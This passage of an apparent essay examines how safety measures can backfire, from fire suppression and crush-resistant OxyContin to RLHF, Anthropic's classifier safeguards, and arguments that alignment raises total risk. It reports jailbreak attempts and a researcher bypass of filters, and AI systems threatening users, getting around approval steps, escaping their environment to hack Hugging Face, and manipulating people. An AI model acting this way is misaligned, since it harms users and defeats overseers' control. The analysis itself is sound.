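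Another simulation study, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, gives a more favourable picture of firefighting in Mediterranean landscapes. Without suppression, more years of bad fire weather increased the area burned by up to 64 per cent. Strong, active suppression cut the area by up to about 89 per cent, and was almost as effective when bad fire weather was more frequent. A weaker, opportunistic strategy cut it by only 9 to 11 per cent.

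Fire suppression has very likely reduced the area burned so far. But it may have increased the total damage in some dry forests, where a single severe fire can kill trees that had survived dozens of mild ones. Nobody has tested this by comparing a forest where fires were suppressed with a similar one left to burn. Protected areas, where crews intervene less, tend to have milder fires, but they differ from other forests in many ways besides firefighting.

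### Warnings and limits

Yearly floods and mild fires did damage, but they also warned people about the danger and limited how much a large disaster could destroy. A family whose cellar floods every spring knows the river reaches the house, buyers will pay less for it, and few people will build a factory next door. A levee removes both the warning and the reason to limit building. It reassures people much as low-tar ratings reassured smokers, except that a levee does protect against ordinary floods.

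Fire suppression has the same two effects, and a third that makes the policy hard to change. Suppression removes the mild fires, and people who experience only extreme ones have little reason to support letting any fire burn, as Kreider and colleagues point out. They therefore demand more suppression.

The protection that small floods provide is easier to replace than the protection from small fires. A small flood does not reduce the water in the next large one, so it limits damage only by influencing what people build. Flood maps, insurance prices and building laws can do that without a flood. A small fire removes fuel. If crews put it out, somebody has to burn or cut that fuel later, and until they do, warnings will not make the forest less flammable.

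Deliberate burning on mild days does this, and progressive suppression would too. But both produce more frequent light smoke, and a mild fire near houses can turn dangerous when the wind changes. Kreider and colleagues suggest fighting fires hard near buildings and less hard elsewhere, but people keep building in places that burn, which leaves fewer areas where fires can be fought less hard.

### The crush-resistant pill

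OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid (a drug that acts like morphine). Purdue Pharma introduced it in 1996 as a pill that released its dose over twelve hours. Anyone who crushed the pill could snort or inject the whole dose at once, which gave an intense high and a much greater risk of death. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the old pill and replaced it with one that turned gummy when crushed.

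Purdue also had commercial reasons for reformulating OxyContin. *Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, which draws on industry documents, finds that the company's interest in such a pill revived when regulators became stricter. But American drug regulators approved the reformulated pill because they expected it to deter abuse, so it counts as a remedy. It worked by that measure, since misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent within four years.

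Blocking one source of harm increases total harm if enough people move to a sufficiently dangerous alternative. Suppose a fraction *s* of the people who give up a reformulated opioid pill switch to a drug that is *m* times as deadly, while the rest come to no harm. Deaths in the group rise when *s* × *m* is greater than 1. If half switch, the new drug has to be more than twice as deadly for deaths to rise.

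In one small survey of OxyContin users, a third had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 per cent of those who switched had moved to heroin. For everyone who switched, taken together, heroin would need to be about 1.4 times as deadly as crushed pills to cancel the benefit of the reformulation. Heroin could easily be that much deadlier, because buyers have no way to check its strength.

Reformulated OxyContin replaced the original everywhere at once, so researchers could not compare states with and without it. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, instead compared states by their rates of OxyContin misuse before the change. The yearly rate ranged from 0.26 per cent of people aged twelve and over in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. If the change pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in states with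 high rates of earlier misuse, such as Rhode Island.

Heroin deaths rose more in states where more people had misused OxyContin before its 2010 reformulation. Until then, a state's rate of OxyContin misuse was almost unrelated to its rate of heroin deaths. By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with a 0.8-point fall in misuse and about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 for each point of misuse that the new pill removed. A one-point change is large, bigger than the gap in misuse between Illinois and Rhode Island.

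The national heroin death rate doubled between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by only 21 per cent without the reformulated pill, which would make the pill responsible for as much as 80 per cent of the increase. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise, so a broader crackdown on opioids is an unlikely explanation. The result also held when they excluded Florida, which was closing clinics that sold opioids freely at about the same time.

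Using monthly data, Evans, Lieber and Power found in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2018) that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a similar downturn. They also sorted states into four groups by how much oxycodone people had used and how many had died from heroin, using those deaths as a sign of how easy heroin was to get. Heroin deaths rose in all four groups, but rose most where both figures had been high.

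### Did total overdose deaths rise?

For the first few years, the new pill seems to have shifted deaths from one drug to another without changing the total much. Evans and colleagues concluded that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the pill prevented. Alpert and colleagues also found no clear change in total overdose deaths, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

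Powell and Pacula (2021) revised this conclusion in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, which extended the state comparison to 2017. They estimated that the new pill added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013, an increase of 14 per cent, and 11.6 in 2017, more than doubling the rate. In a country of 325 million people, the 2017 figure is equivalent to about 38,000 extra deaths that year.

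Their explanation is that former OxyContin users enlarged the market for illegal drugs. From about 2013, dealers increasingly mixed heroin with fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid that is cheap to make. Deaths from synthetic opioids rose fastest in the states where people had misused OxyContin most. Cocaine deaths followed the same pattern only when the victim had also taken a synthetic opioid, which suggests that fentanyl had spread into the cocaine supply or that people were taking the two together. The reformulation may therefore have endangered people who had never taken OxyContin.

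The figure of 11.6 is much less certain than the state comparison behind it. To calculate it, Powell and Pacula had to estimate what would have happened in a state where nobody had misused OxyContin, and no such state exists. Their method also implies that American overdose deaths would have gradually declined after 2010 without the new pill, which they acknowledge may result from extrapolating too far. Within the range they could observe, a state where earlier misuse was one standard deviation (0.23 percentage points) higher had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 in 2017 than it otherwise would have.

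The heroin supply was also changing. Donahoe and Soliman (2025), in *What fueled the illicit opioid epidemic?*, argue that from 2012 Mexican trafficking groups took over the white powder heroin trade from Colombian ones, and that their product varied more in strength and contained fentanyl. Comparing areas that used white powder with those that used black tar heroin, they estimate that the takeover raised heroin deaths by about 230 per cent and fentanyl deaths by about 890 per cent between 2012 and 2019. If states with heavy OxyContin misuse also tended to be white powder states, Powell and Pacula may have attributed deaths to the reformulated pill that the takeover caused. But a takeover in 2012 cannot explain a rise in heroin deaths that began in September 2010. It is also possible that the reformulation led people to switch to heroin, and the takeover then made heroin deadlier.

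In *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021), Zhang and Guth challenge even the early heroin result. Using detailed sales records, they found that generic oxycodone replaced 68 per cent of the lost OxyContin sales. Once they accounted for generic oxycodone, its sales predicted heroin deaths and OxyContin's no longer clearly did. They conclude that the new pill had no overall effect on deaths from opioids or heroin. This weakens the case, but it doesn't explain the timing, since generic oxycodone did not change in August 2010.

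Some people moved from OxyContin to another opioid before they turned to heroin. Graham, de New and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, found that sales of Opana ER, another slow-release opioid that people could crush, roughly doubled in the eighteen months after OxyContin's reformulation. Opana ER's maker introduced a crush-resistant version in February 2012, and heroin deaths then rose again in the states that had used Opana ER most. The researchers estimate that, without Opana ER as an intermediate step, growth in heroin deaths would have been up to a third lower in states with the same earlier use of OxyContin.

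The new pill very probably moved deaths from prescription opioids to heroin, and it did not reduce the total. By 2017 the total was probably higher than it would have been with the old pill, though perhaps by much less than Powell and Pacula's national figure. The pill is therefore a stronger case of backfire than the safety lamp or the cigarette filter. American regulators' advisers were more cautious. The Hospitalist (2020) reported that most of them thought the pill had meaningfully reduced snorting and injecting but not overall opioid abuse or overdoses.

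A crush-resistant pill could still save lives in the long run if fewer people start misusing opioids. Alpert raised this possibility in an article published by the American Economic Association. Powell and Pacula looked for this effect in records of first-time treatment admissions. Through 2017, first-time admissions for heroin had risen more in the states where misuse of the old pill had been most common.

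## How alignment techniques make AI models fit to release

The crush-resistant OxyContin pill needed regulators' approval before it went on sale. AI models also have to meet standards before release, but their developers set most of those standards themselves. After training a powerful model, developers have to make it useful enough to sell and safe enough to release. They do this with alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model do what its developers and users intend, and with safeguards around the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

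### What a freshly trained model does

Developers first train a language model to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. They feed it an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, and adjust it until it is good at guessing the next word or part of a word. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it is much less reliable at answering questions, because questions on the web are often followed by something other than an answer.

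*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of responses from GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more ideas for stories. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one, though it did answer that question about half the time. Both responses would make sense on a page of school exercises. GPT-3 also invented information in 41 per cent of its answers on tasks where it should have used only the text supplied.

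Skilled users could get better results by starting a request with several examples of good answers. Most customers would not want to learn to do this, and a company takes a risk when it offers the public a program that may ignore a question or respond with abuse.

### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. The work had three steps:

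1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and contractors ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

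In the second step, the scores have to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. The usual formula is

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The predicted chance that a contractor chooses A is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if A scores one point more, and 88 per cent if A scores two points more. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

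The reward model predicted the contractors' choices 72 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of the time for contractors whose rankings it had not been trained on. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. The reward model could therefore predict a contractor's choices nearly as well as another contractor could, and it could score any number of answers without a person reading them.

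If a model is trained too heavily on the score, it may produce odd text that scores well but that nobody would like, much as ventilated cigarettes did well on smoking machines. OpenAI limited this by subtracting points when answers differed too much from what the model would have written after the first step.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers over those from GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 had examples to follow. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The small model was better at doing what people asked, though it had not learned more than the large one. The extra training for the largest version of InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks,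 improving alignment was a better investment than building a larger model.

The effect on harm was mixed. InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, no less without that instruction, and much more when told to be toxic. A model that follows instructions well will also follow harmful ones, and the researchers warned that their work made models "easier to misuse".

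### ChatGPT and current training methods

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained with RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023, and its analysts could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

Developers have since added to the method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview outlines the company's current approach. After pretraining, Anthropic trains the model further to behave according to a "constitution", a published document that sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. Paid workers still choose between answers, as they did for InstructGPT, and also try to provoke bad behaviour. Developers now have AI models do much of the rating too, and use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests.

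### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, hoping to make future AI systems safer. Some people who shared that aim came to think the research had done more harm than good, because it made AI profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano disagreed in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' revenue, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody else would have developed it by the time it mattered commercially. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Holding RLHF back would also have hidden how capable the models already were, so progress might have been slower at first and then more abrupt. Developing it gave safety researchers a working technique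 whose failures they could study and on which they could build more ambitious ones.

His most persistent critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. In his view, the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they made controversial statements, and RLHF gave companies much finer control over this.

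Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly for other reasons. It was easy to use, the model behind it was much better than GPT-3, and most people had not noticed how far AI had come.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka thought that total investment in AI was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought human-level AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies that RLHF accounted for at least 4 to 8 weeks.

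Christiano's case depends on how well OpenAI could have done by training a chatbot only to imitate good answers. The InstructGPT experiments give him some support, because the version trained only to imitate did better than GPT-3 prompted with examples. But contractors preferred the full RLHF version to the imitation-only one 73 per cent of the time. OpenAI later offered one model trained to imitate highly rated answers and another trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen tests that showed a real but modest difference between them, though the models may also have differed in other ways.

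Tests on ordinary requests may miss how a chatbot responds when thousands of people try to provoke it, which is what matters most to a company. In February 2023 Microsoft introduced a chatbot, known as Sydney, for its Bing search engine, and it insulted and threatened some users. Habryka took Sydney as an example of a chatbot without RLHF and called it "economically unviable". However, he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Microsoft kept the chatbot running by limiting the length of conversations, so even a badly behaved chatbot could stay on the market in some form.

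It is also hard to say how soon somebody else would have developed RLHF. Habryka said that the only other company using it was Anthropic, whose founders had come from OpenAI. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had also trained a chatbot, Sparrow, with human feedback by September 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, one of the project's leaders, had previously worked on RLHF at OpenAI, so Sparrow is poor evidence that other laboratories would have developed the method independently.

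If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, its benefits for safety research would also have come soon. When a commenter raised this point, Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters. That is true, but it applies equally to any harm from speeding up AI.

The critics' counterfactual also has a weakness. Language models were improving quickly, and the first company to offer a good one on a free, simple website would probably have attracted huge attention, even with a somewhat worse training method. RLHF therefore probably brought popular chatbots forward, as Whitney's gin probably brought forward the cotton boom, but by months rather than many years. Nobody has measured this, and the estimates in weeks are guesses from early 2023, before most of the later investment.

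### The model that Anthropic held back

RLHF made models easier to sell, but by 2026 developers hesitated to release some models because they were so capable. On 7 April that year, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. The model could, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave these abilities as its main reason for withholding the model, and added in a footnote that its safety policy had not required it to do so.

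Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by almost every measure, so poor alignment was not why it held the model back. Alignment had been the concern in February, when the company for the first time spent 24 hours checking an early version for bad behaviour before giving it to staff across the company, in case it damaged their computer systems.

Instead of selling the model, Anthropic gave it to organisations that maintain important software, so that they would have a head start on finding and fixing flaws. It called this programme Project Glasswing. In the announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely".

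Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview, offering the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to anyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and was available only to approved organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

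### What the safeguards block

The main new protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for misuse. Anthropic said at the launch that they covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier detects one of these, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the hacking safeguard first looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity, and a classifier then determines how to handle anything flagged.

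Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, because blocking more broadly makes it less likely that a harmful one will get through. Anthropic also trains the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, controls who has access, and monitors use.

Anthropic considered these protections "robust enough for a general release". It had offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours of attempts. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it could catch people before they used them widely.

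The clearest evidence that safeguards hastened a release comes from Fable 5, which went on sale with almost every biology question blocked, including many from students and patients. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release "by weeks or months". It introduced a better filter in August, which reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent.

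| Model (2026) | Who could use it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Selected partners | Cybersecurity work only |
| Fable 5, June | The public | Hacking and most biology go to a weaker model |
| Mythos 5, June | Approved organisations | Hacking safeguards removed |
| Fable 5.1, September | The public | Can look for flaws in software, but not write programs to exploit them |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Approved organisations | Looser limits for security or biology work |

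In November Anthropic replaced the September versions with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company developed the Fable models to release "Mythos-level capabilities more broadly".

These are the company's own explanations, and describing a product as almost too powerful to sell can be good publicity. But Anthropic lost some business by blocking nearly all of biology, which makes it more likely that the concern was genuine.

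### Nineteen days off the market

An incident in June showed that officials could also make release depend on safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the ban the first known use of American export controls for such a purpose.

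Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

The model came off the market because the government lost confidence in its safeguards, and a new safeguard helped bring it back. The model's actual danger seems to have mattered less. The other models Anthropic tested stayed on sale throughout, even though it found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws and that all of them, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

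### Useful, releasable and less harmful

People often use "making AI safe" to mean three different things: making a model more useful, making it acceptable to release, and reducing the harm from each use. In terms of the break-even rule, the first two push total harm up by increasing use, and only the third pushes it down.

A technique can achieve one of these without the others. In 2022 RLHF made GPT-3 far more useful but did little to prevent deliberate misuse. Fable's classifiers reduce misuse and helped make its release possible, but they make the model slightly less useful. On one programming test in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9 per cent. Anthropic also keeps "helpful only" versions of its models, without safeguards, to test how dangerous the models could be.

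The evidence on usefulness is the strongest, because OpenAI could show people answers from both kinds of model and ask which they preferred. The evidence that safeguards make release possible comes mainly from what Anthropic has written about its decisions and from the suspension in June. It is convincing about Fable 5, but it covers only one company in one year. It also doesn't show how long the public would otherwise have waited for a model this capable, since a competitor might have released one first.

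The evidence on harm per use comes almost entirely from tests. An outside tester sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them disguised with 30 publicly known tricks, and it complied with none. When the classifiers step in, the user still gets a capable assistant. CyberScoop reported that Opus 4.8 averaged about 5 out of 16 on a test of writing exploits, compared with nearly 10 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also tested for harm that a model causes without being asked, and found that Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 on most measures but could still sometimes get around the approvals it was supposed to wait for. Such tests measure how hard it is to make a model misbehave, but they can't measure how many attacks or accidents happen once millions of people are using it.

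How much the safeguards reduced harm also depends on what the release is compared with. Releasing the model to everyone without safeguards would almost certainly have caused far more harm than Fable 5 did. But Anthropic had already refused to do that with Mythos Preview, so without safeguards the model would probably have stayed with a few hundred vetted organisations for some weeks or months longer. Compared with that, releasing Fable 5 may have added some harm during those months, even if only a tiny share of its users got past the filters.

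## Arguments that better alignment could raise total risk

Stronger safeguards let Anthropic release Fable 5 sooner than it otherwise would have, by weeks or months. Several philosophers and AI researchers think better alignment techniques could have a similar effect on a much larger scale, leading developers to build and release models so dangerous that total risk rises. Most of them worry about catastrophes that have not happened, such as people losing control of AI systems or using them to kill huge numbers of people. Their arguments therefore depend on their premises and can't be checked against death counts, as claims about the coalfields can.

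### Visible problems and hidden ones

In November 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, argued that some of the most obviously useful safety work may do harm. Company leaders and officials can see and understand some of AI's problems, such as a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon. Other problems are hard to explain or easy to overlook. One reader suggested that people might gradually lose power over their societies even if every AI system did what its users asked.

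Dai assumed that leaders are unlikely to release a model with a serious problem they can see, but may well release one with problems they cannot see. If so, solving the visible problems leads to an earlier release and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones.

Suppose researchers will solve the visible problems of a powerful kind of AI in ten years and the hidden ones in twelve. If leaders deploy it once the visible problems are solved, people live with a dangerous model for two years. If extra work solves the visible problems in five years but doesn't help with the hidden ones, people live with a dangerous model for seven years.

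But if competition would force a release in year five whatever state the model was in, the extra work would not change the release date. The model would have only hidden problems instead of both hidden and visible ones, so the work would be purely good.

Many of Dai's readers doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. About a week later, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. *Have we already lost part 2 reasons for doom*, an essay from April 2026, notes that many developers' voluntary safety policies never mention withdrawing a model, and that xAI had plausibly broken its own. Anthropic, however, did hold back Mythos Preview because of a danger its leaders could see. Dai's premise therefore seems true of some developers some of the time. The least patient developer able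 to build a model of a given power determines how long the public waits for one.

Dai's argument also depends on the assumption that work on visible problems does little to solve hidden ones. Paul Christiano had defended RLHF partly by arguing that researchers have to align today's models before they can learn to align stronger ones. Dai answered that there may be even more obscure problems that this approach would never address. In the example, the extra work brings release forward by five years, so it lengthens the dangerous period unless it also brings the solution to the hidden problems forward by at least five years. Another reader thought that fixing visible problems often makes hidden ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example, presumably because a model trained to please raters may learn to hide its faults from them.

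The same reader was suspicious of any argument that good work is bad because other people will respond badly to it, which is close to Hirschman's complaint about claims of perversity. Dai replied that the same defence would excuse research into making AI more powerful, since that too does harm only if somebody releases the result too early. Dai is right that other people's responses count in both cases, but that does not show how large those responses are.

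### The climber who is sure to fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her, so the kind thing is to refuse.

The three philosophers then apply the same reasoning to AI, with four premises:

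1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

If all four are true, people should not make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, with a conclusion that is hard to believe but an argument they find disturbingly hard to refute. They do not object to safety measures in general. Sterilising a scalpel, for instance, does not allow anyone to build a more dangerous one.

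Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. Every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety also requires precise control, whereas a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. Finally, developers could use powerful AI to improve safety, but the balance between its power to protect and its power to harm would fluctuate, and a disaster could happen during a brief period when the power to harm was greater.

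Whether failure is certain depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a failure is 1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent within a century and more than 99 per cent within five centuries. But if the chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total for all time is less than 2 per cent. A ceiling on reliability would mean the risk could not keep falling this way unless people stopped building more powerful systems. A failure might still happen after they stopped, but a later failure would no longer be worse than an earlier one.

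The argument doesn't require certainty, though it is weaker without it. By the break-even rule, if a safety measure halves the chance of failure, it backfires only if the later failure is more than twice as bad. If the later failure would be a thousand times as bad, the measure helps only if it cuts the chance to less than a thousandth of its original level. Whether a measure backfires therefore depends on whether severity grows faster than the chance of failure shrinks, and Cappelen and colleagues estimate neither.

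Another reply is to limit the damage from a failure, as a net under the climber would. This reply disputes the second premise, since a more powerful AI might then fail without doing more harm. The philosophers answer that damage control depends on the same fallible people and devices, and that undoing harm is harder than causing it, just as ripples in a pond are harder to smooth out than to make. Damage control might also make the date of a failure less predictable, which can raise the average harm. For example, if harm grows with the square of the number of years before failure, a failure in year five does 25 units of harm, while an even chance of failure in year two or year eight does 34 on average.

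They concede that fixing handles to the rock could be a good idea, because handles would help the climber go higher but also give her something to grab if she fell. Many real safeguards are more like handles than chalk. Monitoring that lets a developer stop a misbehaving agent makes the developer more willing to run the agent, but it also limits what the agent can do before somebody notices.

The last group of replies, which the philosophers call holism, concerns what happens after the first failure. People might learn from it, or AI might do enough good to outweigh the harm. Or catastrophe might already be inevitable, but preventing smaller disasters before it would still save lives. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and someone can save only the village. They should still save it, even though the first attack to succeed will then be the bigger one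 on the town. The philosophers treat holism as a challenge to the third premise, but it fits better as an objection to the second, because under holism the size of the first disaster doesn't determine how badly things go overall.

They answer that if safety measures make each climb end worse, this is true however many climbs there are, and that the benefits of AI are too speculative to gamble on. They also think it implausible that anyone could be sure of a final catastrophe, because a superintelligent AI might ignore us, as we mostly ignore ants. That is reasonable, but it is in tension with the premise that some failure is certain, even if 10,000 deaths are much more likely than the end of humanity.

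The levee example could strengthen the argument that better alignment raises total risk. People learned from small floods not to build by the river, and developers may learn from small AI failures to slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A technique that prevented the escape would also have removed the warning. But realistic tests can provide warnings without real victims, just as flood maps can show people where not to build before a flood happens.

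The story differs from AI most in having only one climber and one supply of chalk. AI has several developers, and a safety researcher who refuses to help one of them does not stop the others from going ahead.

### Obedient models in the wrong hands

Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that a model that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do harm. Yum was responding to a proposal to build AI as "language agents", which use a language model to plan and act, and so are comparatively easy to align. Yum accepted that this would make people less likely to lose control of AI, but argued that criminals and terrorists could control such agents too. Yum concluded that progress in alignment would probably make the world less safe overall.

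Suppose that, without an alignment technique, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe from a model pursuing the wrong goals and a 5 per cent chance of one from deliberate misuse. If the technique lowers the first risk to 4 per cent and raises the second to 8, the sum falls from 15 to 12. If it raises the second to 12 instead, the sum rises to 16, so the technique has increased the total risk.

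Kirk-Giannini, who helped develop the language-agent proposal, replied to Yum in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*. Yum had listed good results of aligned AI, such as better cancer detection, and bad ones, such as cyberattacks and wider surveillance, and judged that the bad outweighed the good. Kirk-Giannini objected that most of these would happen whether or not anybody solved alignment, because they depend on ordinary progress in computer vision and language models. The comparison should depend on how much alignment changes the likelihood of each. Yum's list also left out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which alignment is supposed to prevent.

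Yum treated misalignment as mostly harmless, citing mistranslated names and bizarre computer-generated images. Kirk-Giannini answered that people who fear misalignment are thinking of advanced agents that competently do things nobody intended. Events have since supported this concern. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face, and Anthropic models manipulating people on the internet.

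Neither Yum nor Kirk-Giannini estimates how much misuse would grow, so Kirk-Giannini shows only that Yum's conclusion is unproven, not that it is wrong. InstructGPT did get better at following harmful instructions as well as harmless ones. But a developer can also train a model to refuse some requests, and can put filters around it, as Anthropic did with Fable. Yum's argument is strongest for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the refusals while keeping the model's ability to follow instructions.

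The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues more generally that no technical advance in safety is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it. An obedient AI can help its user build a dangerous one. Tools for understanding what happens inside a model help developers work faster, and a truthful AI will also answer truthfully when the user is building something reckless. Critch thinks advances in alignment almost always speed up AI development, because companies immediately put them into products and into tools for their own programmers.

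Critch did not conclude that researchers should stop. Faster progress might sometimes be safer, for example if a delay would let a huge stock of computing power build up that a later AI could suddenly exploit. He was also glad that OpenAI had released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public start dealing with what was coming. He advised researchers to work out who will use their research and how. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether alignment research in general raises or lowers risk.

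### When only careful developers adopt it

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that safety research could make an AI catastrophe more likely unless governments enforce safety standards. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of such a catastrophe.) The essay assumes that developers with better models improve them faster, that caution slows a developer down, and that reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also assumes that, without enforced standards, cautious developers will adopt more of the new safety measures than reckless ones. The cautious developers would then fall behind, investors would move their money to the reckless ones, and reckless developers would have the most powerful models.

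Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if a cautious developer leads and 30 per cent if a reckless one does. If each is equally likely to lead, the overall chance is 20 per cent. New safety research halves the risk under the cautious developer to 5 per cent but slows that developer down. The overall risk falls if the cautious developer's chance of leading stays above 40 per cent, and rises if it drops below that.

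The author says the premise that caution slows developers down is perhaps the weakest. In its favour, the author mentions that the US government had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred federal contractors from using its products. But businesses may prefer a supplier whose models don't leak their data, and a reckless developer may suffer an accident that sets it back. Even the worst developers may adopt some of the research. The author proposes more money for lobbying and policy work, so that everybody has to meet the same standards.

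Dai worries that safety work makes release easier, whereas the concern in the essay is that it slows release for developers who take it seriously. Both can happen, but usually not with the same piece of work. RLHF made models more popular with customers, so even careless developers had good reason to adopt it. Techniques that help sell models are therefore more likely to speed everyone up. A long series of tests before release attracts no customers, and reckless developers will skip it if they can, so precautions that take time are more likely to put careful developers at a disadvantage.

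### Models of a race between developers

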